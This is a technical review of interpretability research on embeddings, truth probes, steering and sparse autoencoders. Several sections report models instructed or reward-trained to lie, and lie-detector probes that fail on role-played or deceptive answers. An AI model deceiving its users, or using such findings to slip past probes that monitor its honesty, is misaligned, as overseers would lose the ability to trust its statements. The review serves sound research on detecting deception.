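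Ethayarajh's own paper contains evidence that the recurring part of a word's vectors is useful. The first direction from each word's occurrences can serve as a single fixed vector for that word. One test of these fixed vectors is whether words that people judge to be similar get similar vectors. On SimLex-999, a collection of such judgements, vectors from BERT's first layer scored .315 and those from its last layer scored .233. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one vector from the start, scored .194. GPT-2's vectors scored lower than GloVe's, between .126 and .174 in the four layers reported.

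### A few dimensions can dominate the cosine

Adding (20, 20) to both contextual vectors for "bank" raised their cosine from .38 to .98. A single dimension can have the same effect. If both vectors had 100 as a third number, their cosine would be more than .99.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions, which they called "rogue dimensions", can account for most of the average cosine between token vectors in real models. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions, and compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens at each layer. In layer 11 of XLNet, one dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions accounted for about 97%.

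To see whether the models relied on these dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero one at a time in the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. In BERT, a dimension's contribution to cosine similarity matched its effect on the predictions more closely. The values of the dominant dimensions depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input.

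They then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five most dominant dimensions at each layer. The average cosine between random words never rose above .25, and self-similarity was high in every layer of all four models. So the apparent loss of a word's identity in the upper layers is due in large part to fewer than 1% of the dimensions. Whether to discard them depends on what is being asked. They are part of the activation, so the full vectors do vary as much as the raw figures suggest. But if the question is what the model keeps and uses, the answer should not depend on dimensions that have little effect on its predictions.

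### Newer models

More recent models also have crowded vectors. According to *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the similarity between words in Llama models is fairly steady in the middle layers and rises towards the last layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token embeddings of six recent models and reports that those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next-highest model. Because models can differ this much, a cosine of .6 may mean quite different things in different models.

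*Everyone Was Right* (2026) estimates more directly how much of an activation depends on the token's word. Without knowing the word, the best guess for a token's activation is the average over all tokens. If the word is known, one can guess the average for that word instead, and the reduction in squared error shows how much the word accounts for. If the overall average in the two-dimensional example were (2, 0), guessing it for (3, 1) and (3, −1) would give a squared error of 2 each. Guessing the word's own average, (3, 0), would halve the error to 1 each. By this measure, half of what distinguishes the two vectors from the overall average is constant, whereas the corrected explained share was 3%.

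The study applied this measure to the deepest layer of six models from two families, Pythia and BabyLM. The table gives the results of its part-of-speech analysis. The middle column adds the contribution of part of speech, both in general and for particular words.

| Model | Word alone | Word and part of speech | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 38.4% | 61.6% |
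| BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 30.5% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 28.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the remainder comes from context. The word's share falls as the models get larger, in both families. It also falls with size in a second analysis based on grammatical role, where it ranges from 24.9% to 38.4%. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so the share may be smaller still in the models people now use. The figures apply only to the deepest layer, which usually reflects the next token more than the current one, so the word's share may be higher in the middle of the network.

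In a model's later layers, the vectors for two senses of a word can become more similar while the next-word predictions they lead to grow further apart. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared activations for words with two senses, such as "bear" the animal and "bear" meaning endure, in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. In Qwen, the median distance between the two uses rose from .38 in the early layers to .63 in the middle, then fell to .42 in the late layers. The other models had the same rise and fall. But the predictions that the researchers read off at each layer kept growing further apart through the late layers.

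The researchers also swapped activations between sentences. In Qwen, they compared the ten most likely next tokens after each swap with those of the sentence that supplied the activation. Fewer than a quarter matched after a swap in the early layers, about two-thirds in the middle layers, and 95% in the late layers. The middle-layer result is better evidence than the late-layer one that the activation has a causal role, because many layers of calculation still follow the swap. A high match is expected in the late layers because the model calculates its prediction at a given position from the final activation there.

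Some of the variation in this experiment may have nothing to do with word sense. One of the pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money." In both sentences the clue to the meaning comes after "bank", so a decoder-only model can't use it when computing the activation for "bank". The two activations differ because "The" comes before the word in one sentence and "I need to go to the" in the other. A control showed that changing a word's position and grammatical role was not enough to explain the distances in Llama. "Cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" gave a median distance of .22 in the middle layers, compared with .55 for words with two senses. A stronger control would compare unrelated sentences that use a word in the same sense. Without one, we can't tell how much of the .55 comes from the change in sense rather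 than the change of sentence.

All these experiments hold the word constant and vary the text around it. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) instead held the meaning of a whole sentence constant and varied the words. They tested DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on English sentences paired with paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They then checked whether sentences whose vectors were close neighbours in the first set had paraphrases whose vectors were close neighbours in the second. A score of 1 means that the nearest neighbours always correspond, and 0 means that the two sets are unrelated.

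The score was low in the early layers, where different wording produces different activations, and high from the central layers almost to the end. The researchers then averaged the activations for each sentence's translations into six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish, and removed the direction of that average from the English activations. This sharply reduced the score for paraphrases in the central layers. Removing the direction for an unrelated sentence reduced it less. DeepSeek-V3's activations therefore seem to have a component that persists when the words, their order and even the language change. A critic could reply that sentences with the same meaning also occur in similar surroundings, so this result alone doesn't show that the component is semantic.

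### The row that never changes

A word's token embedding is the same in every sentence by design, so the measurements here concern what information it contains. Grindrod and Grindrod clustered RoBERTa-base's embeddings and found that many clusters grouped words by meaning, but others grouped them by spelling or grammar. For instance, some clusters contained only capitalised words, and one contained words ending in "-ing".

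Because interpreting clusters by reading them is a matter of judgement, Grindrod and Grindrod added a statistical test. Psychologists have collected ratings of thousands of English words for properties such as pleasantness. If the embeddings contained no information related to pleasantness, each cluster should have roughly the same mix of pleasant and unpleasant words as the whole vocabulary.

One cluster includes "horrible", "bizarre" and "disgusting". Of its 340 words with a pleasantness rating, 270 fall in the lowest three of eight categories. That is 79%, compared with 18% of all rated words in the vocabulary. To judge whether a mix like this could be due to chance, Grindrod and Grindrod calculated its probability under random sampling. For a cluster of m words with C₁ to C₈ in the eight categories, where pᵢ is the share of the whole vocabulary in category i:

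P = (m! / (C₁! × … × C₈!)) × p₁^C₁ × … × p₈^C₈

They then drew 100,000 random sets of the same size and calculated the same quantity for each. A cluster counted as sensitive to a property if its mix was less probable than almost all of the random ones, with a threshold of 5 in 100,000. They repeated this for all 200 clusters and all five properties.

| Property | What the ratings describe | Rated tokens | Sensitive clusters |
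|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | How pleasant the word is | 8,751 | 27 |
| Concreteness | How far it refers to something perceptible | 12,334 | 60 |
| Iconicity | How far its form resembles its meaning, as with "boom" | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | How much of a swear word it is | 1,085 | 6 |
| Age of acquisition | The age at which people learn it | 10,574 | 36 |

In all, 73 clusters were sensitive to at least one property. With 1,000 tests at this threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one positive result on average. Grindrod and Grindrod still discount two of the six taboo clusters, because those two had only one rated word each, and one of the age-of-acquisition clusters, because it had only five. They are also sceptical of the iconicity results, because none of the nine clusters clearly captures iconicity and short words may simply tend to be rated as more iconic.

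Anisotropy is less of a problem here than in the studies based on cosines. The clustering method, k-means, groups vectors by the distances between them, and shifting every vector by the same amount leaves those distances unchanged. But a dimension that varied greatly from word to word could still influence the clusters disproportionately.

These results strengthen the case that token embeddings are more than placeholders, but they don't establish that any cluster is about the property it is sensitive to. For example, the cluster of medical terms tested as sensitive to taboo, probably because words like "cancer" have high taboo ratings. The researchers also judged for themselves that 67 clusters were united by meaning, and no independent raters checked the labels. Someone who knows that an algorithm grouped a list of words may find a theme in it too easily.

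RoBERTa-base is also a small model from 2019, and it reads text in both directions, unlike most current models. Larger models have more layers for working out what a word means, so they could do more of this in later layers and store less in the embedding. But they also have more numbers per token, which gives them room to store more there. Only repeating the study on current models would show which effect is larger.

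BERT's token embedding for "suit", like the one for "rock", mixes several senses. According to *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations*, these are the garment, the lawsuit and the verb meaning "be convenient". If the embedding is the word's standing meaning, that meaning doesn't determine which of the three senses the word has in a given sentence.

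## Concept directions: what holds across prompts and what reverses

The layers above the token embedding have to add the information that distinguishes "suit" meaning a lawsuit from "suit" meaning a garment. Interpretability researchers usually look for this information as directions, and they have to measure whether a given direction holds across prompts.

### How to find a direction

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for truth. She runs several hundred true and false statements through a model and records the activation at the full stop of each. The simplest method is then to average the activations in each group and subtract:

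θ = mean(true) − mean(false)

The other common method is logistic regression. It adjusts a direction w and an offset b until the following formula gives probabilities near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones, where x is a statement's activation:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The two methods can give different directions from the same activations. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, where truth adds (1, 0) and falsehood adds (−1, 0). Statements about cities also add (2, 2), and statements about numbers add (−2, −2).

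| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about cities | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, about numbers | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, about cities | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, about numbers | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves activations in this example, but a probe using it misclassifies two of the four statements. Logistic regression finds (1, −1) and classifies all four correctly, although neither truth nor topic moves activations in that direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) described this weakness of logistic regression and proposed the difference of means as a better way to find the truth direction.

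### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identified at least three versions of it. In the first, a concept is a step that many pairs of words share, so the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In the second, it is whatever a linear probe measures, such as how likely the output is to be in French. In the third, it is a vector that researchers can add to an activation, a method known as steering, to change that concept and nothing else.

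Park and colleagues proved that the versions are closely connected at the last layer. Let λ be the final activation, and γ the vector whose dot product with λ gives a word's score before softmax. If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the part of the softmax formula that covers the whole vocabulary cancels out, leaving:

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the difference in brackets points the same way for every such pair, that direction serves as a probe for whether the next word will be the male or the female one. Take γ(king) = (1, 0), γ(queen) = (1, 2) and λ = (3, 0.5). The right-hand side is 1, which makes "queen" about 2.7 times as probable as "king". Adding (0, 1) to λ raises the right-hand side to 3 and the ratio to about 20. To count as a steering vector for gender, (0, 1) must also leave the odds between "king" and the French "roi" unchanged.

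A probe trained on examples may detect other concepts along with the intended one. Park and colleagues point out that if a model's French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

Park and colleagues also showed that training does not determine the angles between directions. Suppose we double the first number in every word's vector and halve the first number in every final activation. The dot products between them stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of .6. They therefore chose a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. Exactly opposite directions stay opposite under any such rescaling, so a finding that a direction has reversed depends less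 on how angles are measured than a finding that two directions are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

### Truth directions on new topics

Some of the best-known evidence that a direction carries over to new text concerns truth. Marks and Tegmark used LLaMA-2 models, which are now very old. They trained probes on simple comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, every probing method they tried was more than 95% accurate, which shared subject matter can't explain.

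A direction might do well on such tests by tracking how probable the text is, because true statements are often probable. For statements that put a city in a country, truth and probability had a correlation of .85 in the largest model, but for negated city statements the correlation was −.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained only to tell probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, so the truth probes must have found something else.

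Marks and Tegmark also used the truth direction to steer the models. Their prompt contained two Spanish statements labelled true or false and a third for the model to label. They added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it from true ones. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction given by the difference of means from city statements and their negations scored .85 when added and .97 when subtracted. Logistic regression on the same statements gave a direction that classified about as well but scored only .33 and .52.

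The difference of means between probable and improbable text was a poor guide to truth, yet it scored .70 and .54 when used for steering. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring what a direction means from its steering effect. The scores may be due to the .95 correlation between truth and probability among the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledged that their statements were too uncontroversial to distinguish being true from being commonly believed or verifiable.

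### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that an earlier truth probe failed on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied this failure in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe at each layer on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed.

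From layer 4 the probe was almost perfect on plain statements. On negated ones it scored about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it started to handle both only in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that mismatches like this may occur because the direction tracks close association, which Paris and France have whether or not the sentence contains "not". Association goes with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

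Poulis and colleagues then compared two directions, one that reverses with negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the other about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse explained more. A researcher who used only affirmative statements at layer 7 would therefore find a direction that was stable over any number of cities and mistake it for a truth direction.

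The depth at which truth becomes readable also depends on the task, from early to middle layers for simple facts to much later layers for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". Telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changes the truth directions.

### Opposite day

All these probes were applied to single statements or very short prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Most of their experiments used the largest version of Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights.

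They prepared sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the word "yes". They followed each question with "Yes" and, separately, with "No", as though the model had just given that answer, and recorded the activation at that word. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", to find a direction for factuality.

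To summarise how well the direction worked, they added up a margin over the questions, where φ is the probe's score for an answer:

margin = Σ [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)]

For the question about sound, invented scores might be:

Before a conversation, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the margin is 3 − (−2) = 5. After it, "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, so the margin is −1 − 2 = −3.

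A negative margin means the wrong answers now lie further towards the factual end than the correct ones. The margin doesn't change when both scores shift by the same amount. If a conversation lowered both original scores by 4, the margin would still be 5, but the probe would classify both answers as non-factual.

In the first test, a short scripted exchange, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model complies, stating for example that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. By the end, the margin for new science questions was negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

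Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had found which answer suited the situation, which is normally the factual answer because developers train chat models to answer factually. They therefore trained another probe on generic questions, both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled the answers by fact in both cases. This gave them a factuality direction designed to stay the same when the prompt inverts the model's answers, and they used it for their main experiments on conversations.

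### Two replayed conversations

In the first conversation, a published exchange, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers fed it both scripts as if it had and tested it at successive points.

Throughout both conversations, the answers to generic questions stayed roughly in place, with correct answers on the factual side. The answers to questions about the conversation's topic reversed, even with the more robust probe. Lampinen and colleagues labelled "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). Some people would dispute that label, and the researchers added the chakras conversation partly because its questions have clearer answers.

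They chose the layer partly by how well probes did on generic questions after these same conversations, which favours stability for those questions. But the contrast between generic and topical questions did not depend on that choice. Their order stayed the same at every layer after factuality became reliably readable, at about layers 24 to 26.

Gemma's own answers are separate evidence, because no probe is involved. This table gives the percentage that it got right.

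| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

On questions about chakras, the model's answers and the probe's output changed together. Under the opposite day prompt, accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8%, but training could still produce a factuality direction that held up under that prompt. Bad answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped separating fact from falsehood internally.

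Several variations help show what drives the reversal. Holding the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, instead of replaying a script, gave a similar result. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the factuality scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Adding one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies, moved the scores partway back.

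Stories changed the factuality scores much less than the conversations did. Adding a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them, and a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight Gemma, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, reversed on opposite day. It answered the consciousness questions at about chance level from the start, so it had no reliable baseline for the longer-conversation tests.

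The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations just before the answer that predicted "yes", and added it to the activations. This pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakras questions when there was no earlier conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was much the same with or without an earlier conversation.

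The study covers few conversations and few concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. The main probes read activations after the answer had already appeared, so the experiments can't easily show whether those activations influence what the model does. The steering experiments don't show this either, since they used a different direction at a different position. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing. The study did not identify the mechanism behind the changes.

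### When two labels always agree

The first opposite-day probe had a problem because the fact and the expected answer agreed in every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to isolate this problem. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are identical for allies, so a probe trained only on ally prompts cannot distinguish the two.

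Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of .006 on rival conversations, but a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that the model had inverted its representation of truth. The second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of it. In a version where a model had to work out the bit, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000, though only in deeper layers.

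Refitting a probe for each prompt can also change whether truth appears to "reverse". Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with different instructions to deceive rivals. Under one of them, a newly fitted probe scored .080 with rivals and a probe kept from another prompt scored .986, though both were perfect with allies. Keeping the old probe is not always safer. One that Jayabahu carried over from the stated bit to the inferred bit scored as low as .282, while new probes reached 1.000.

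### Honest and lying instructions

The studies so far compare prompts at a chosen layer or follow one kind of statement through the layers. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) did both in *Representations in Motion*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true, and told it either to be honest or to lie. At each of the 32 layers, they took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements under each instruction, then calculated the cosine between the two resulting directions.

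In earlier layers the two directions were roughly parallel. Starting around layer 9, the angle between them widened past 90 degrees until they were nearly opposite. The same pattern appeared across a wide range of instructions to lie, and also when the prompt only gave the model a motive to lie, such as selling cars for a company with a rigged emissions test.

The same thing happened in a task unrelated to truth. Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to identify which side the plant is on from either Alice's or Bob's point of view. The left–right directions for the two views began parallel and ended nearly opposite.

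Some reversal in the top layers is expected, because activations there largely reflect the next word. For a true statement, the next word is "True" under the honest instruction and "False" under the lying one, just as the answer about the plant is "left" in one case and "right" in the other. But the reversal starts well before the top layers.

Yang and colleagues measured it as the largest fall in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second, on a scale from 0 to 2. They then shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how often a fall at least as large occurred by chance.

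| Task | Average fall in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below .0001 |
| Taking another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | below .0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.162 | .632 |
| Questions the model reliably gets wrong | 0.881 | .0003 |

Yang and colleagues count agreeing with the user as another case of rotation, but shuffled labels matched or beat its score about 63% of the time, so this test does not support that claim. The last row was meant as a control without rotation. Its low p-value is hard to interpret because true and false statements separated less cleanly there and a single direction described them poorly.

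To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers also ran the honest prompt but replaced the output of selected attention heads with its average from the lying prompts. A few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, had a large effect on the answer. Replacing more of these heads moved the answers towards lying and rotated the truth direction further, while replacing the same number of random heads did almost nothing. Yang and colleagues do not conclude that the rotation causes the lying, and the same heads could produce both.

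Whether this model's truth direction is invariant between honest and lying prompts depends on the layer. The direction is invariant in the earlier layers where truth first becomes readable, but almost reversed near the top. Anyone claiming invariance therefore has to specify the layer too.

### Three readings of a reversal

When Gemma's factuality scores for chakras reversed, at least three different things could have happened:

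- The direction stands for truth, and the model's verdict changed. It now takes different claims about chakras to be true.
- The direction stands throughout for what the current role would assert, and the role changed.
- The direction stands for different things at different times, such as fact in a short prompt and something else late in a conversation.

Only the last of these conflicts with premise 3, that the item makes the same contribution wherever it occurs. A thermometer's readings don't change their meaning when they go from 30 degrees in July to 0 in January. Similarly, "what the current role would assert" is a constant rule whose value depends on the context, much like Kaplan's rule for "I". So a defender of fixed meaning can accept every reversal Lampinen and colleagues found if one of the first two descriptions is right.

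The stability of generic questions is consistent with a changed verdict, since a conversation about chakras has no bearing on sound in space. But the scores swung back and forth during the scripted argument, and one exchange of self-criticism partly undid the chakras reversal, so the model's verdict would have to change remarkably often. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to explain their results by role-play, and the weak effect of stories supports them, because telling a story doesn't require the model to speak as someone who believes it.

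In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested claims that are now known to be false but that the figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The model adopted the role every time, but its truth scores for these claims hardly changed, which the role explanation does not predict. These claims still scored somewhat higher than other false claims that the figure would have rejected. The direction that separates the two kinds of false claim was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −.003), though whether directions are perpendicular depends on how angles are measured.

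Their tests with retrained models show more clearly what a genuine change of verdict might look like. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training Llama on in-character answers raised the period beliefs by only .05. The model defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged. Training a model on narrowly harmful material, which can make it behave badly in general, raised false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by .28. Across all the false claims tested, that model defended 56% when challenged and reasoned from 82%. However, retraining changed these models' weights, whereas Gemma's weights stayed the same throughout its conversations.

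The two studies used different models, and a long conversation may draw a model more deeply into a role than a description of Darwin does. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the claims in the user's message. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves open whether the model would have made the claims itself. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the claims in the model's own turn.

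Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded sometimes as a normal assistant and sometimes as characters such as a flat-earther or a phlogiston chemist. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the characters' false answers, particularly when true and false answers both appeared under the character's prompt. Three further tests separated truth from how likely the answer is, whether it follows instructions, and what the character believes, one at a time. All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction, passed all three. It seems that some directions labeled "truth" depend on a role or an instruction and others don't, so the role explanation may hold for one probe but not another in the same model.

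The strongest evidence that a direction's content shifts comes from steering, since adding the same direction pushed Gemma towards "yes" before the chakras conversation and towards "no" after it. The early-layer probe that fails on negation is weaker evidence, because it can track close association throughout, with only the researcher's label being wrong.

### Telling them apart

Lampinen and colleagues' probe still works in the opposite-day setting, so it does more than predict the next answer. But someone playing opposite day knows that their answers are false, whereas the character in the chakras conversation apparently believes its answers. An experiment would have to distinguish between what a character says, what it privately believes and what the model itself relies on.

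An experimenter could build on one of von Klinski and colleagues' tests, in which the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. The experimenter would hold long conversations in which such a character says one thing and believes another, and score the claims with a direction fixed in advance. At the end of the conversation, the experimenter would fit a new direction on generic questions. They would also end the role-play and set a practical task that depends on the claim.

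| Test | The verdict changed | The direction follows the role | The direction's content shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character says one thing and believes another | Scores follow the claim the model relies on in the later task | Scores follow what the character says | No single rule fits the scores before and after |
| The role-play ends | Scores stay reversed, and the model still relies on the new claim | Scores return, and the model relies on the old claim | Scores and reliance may come apart |
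| A new direction from generic questions | Close to the old one | Close to the old one | May differ, and steering along the old one may have a new effect |

If the scores followed Nora's private belief instead of her words, the direction would still depend on the role, but it would be wrong to describe it as "what the role would assert". Which of the two the scores follow may also differ between topics, as the effect of steering did in Gemma.

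## Sparse-autoencoder features: stable across prompts, less stable across training runs

A probe starts from a researcher's idea of what to look for, such as truth, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations alone. People or other models label the features afterwards. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token.

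An SAE stores each feature's direction in its own weights, so the direction is the same in every prompt, just as the token embedding for "bank" is. This constancy is therefore not a discovery about the model. Experiments can test whether the feature is active only on one sort of text (specificity), whether it is active every time that sort of text appears (coverage), and whether it then has the same effect on the model's later calculations. Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it responds to a single concept.

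### Three concepts in two numbers

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons, the individual intermediate values in a feedforward network, are hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

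Suppose a model with only two numbers per token has to keep track of coffee, tennis and the weather. It could use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

coffee (1, 0), tennis (−.5, .87), weather (−.5, −.87)

A token about coffee at strength 2 has the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so only coffee gets a positive score. The model can keep three concepts in two numbers this way only if the concepts rarely occur together. A token about both coffee and tennis, at strength 2 each, has the activation (1, 1.74). The scores for coffee and tennis are about 1 each, half of what they should be.

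### How an SAE finds directions

The purpose of an SAE is to undo superposition. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder works out how strongly each feature is present in an activation x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of numbers for feature i, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0. A decoder then rebuilds the activation. It multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by the feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector c:

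x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large set of activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to 0, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

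With the three directions above and λ = .1, one feature at strength 2 rebuilds the coffee token (2, 0) exactly, so the loss is only the penalty, .1 × 2 = .2. Another dictionary might have the same directions rotated by 60 degrees: (.5, .87), (.5, −.87) and (−1, 0). It needs its first two features at strength 2 each to rebuild the token exactly, which gives a loss of .4. The penalty therefore favours the first dictionary, in which one concept takes up one feature. Many newer SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, have no such penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each token.

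### The early evidence

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer model that had 512 neurons, and studied one SAE with 4,096 features in detail. Some features seemed to correspond to particular sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. To test the specificity of these features, the researchers calculated how likely such tokens were when the feature was active. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that several had specific effects. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

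Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from March 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its middle layer. An average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

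One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers tested how specific this feature and three others were by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of each feature's activations fitted its label. The strong activations all fitted well. The bridge feature also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. All four features responded to relevant images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text, and many features in the SAEs responded to the same concept in several languages. Shared wording can't explain either result. However, the researchers chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, so those four don't show what a typical feature is like.

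Templeton and colleagues tested a feature's effect by changing its strength and watching the output. In one example, recounted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), raising a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum changed Claude's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

Templeton and colleagues set out to show, for each feature, that the concept was present whenever the feature was active and that changing the feature changed the model's behaviour accordingly. Both claims could be true even if the feature was often inactive when the concept was present.

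### The S in "short"

The loss formula causes features to miss some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a feature for words starting with S that can be inactive on "short", while a separate feature for that word is active instead. Researchers call this absorption because the specific feature has taken over part of the general one's direction.

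Suppose the feature for S has the direction (1, 0), the feature for "short" has the direction (0, 1), and the activation for "short" is (1, 1). Reconstructing the activation takes both features at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. If the direction for "short" turns to (.71, .71), that feature can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good, because "short" always starts with S. The SAE therefore has a lower loss when the feature for S does not activate on some of the words it should cover.

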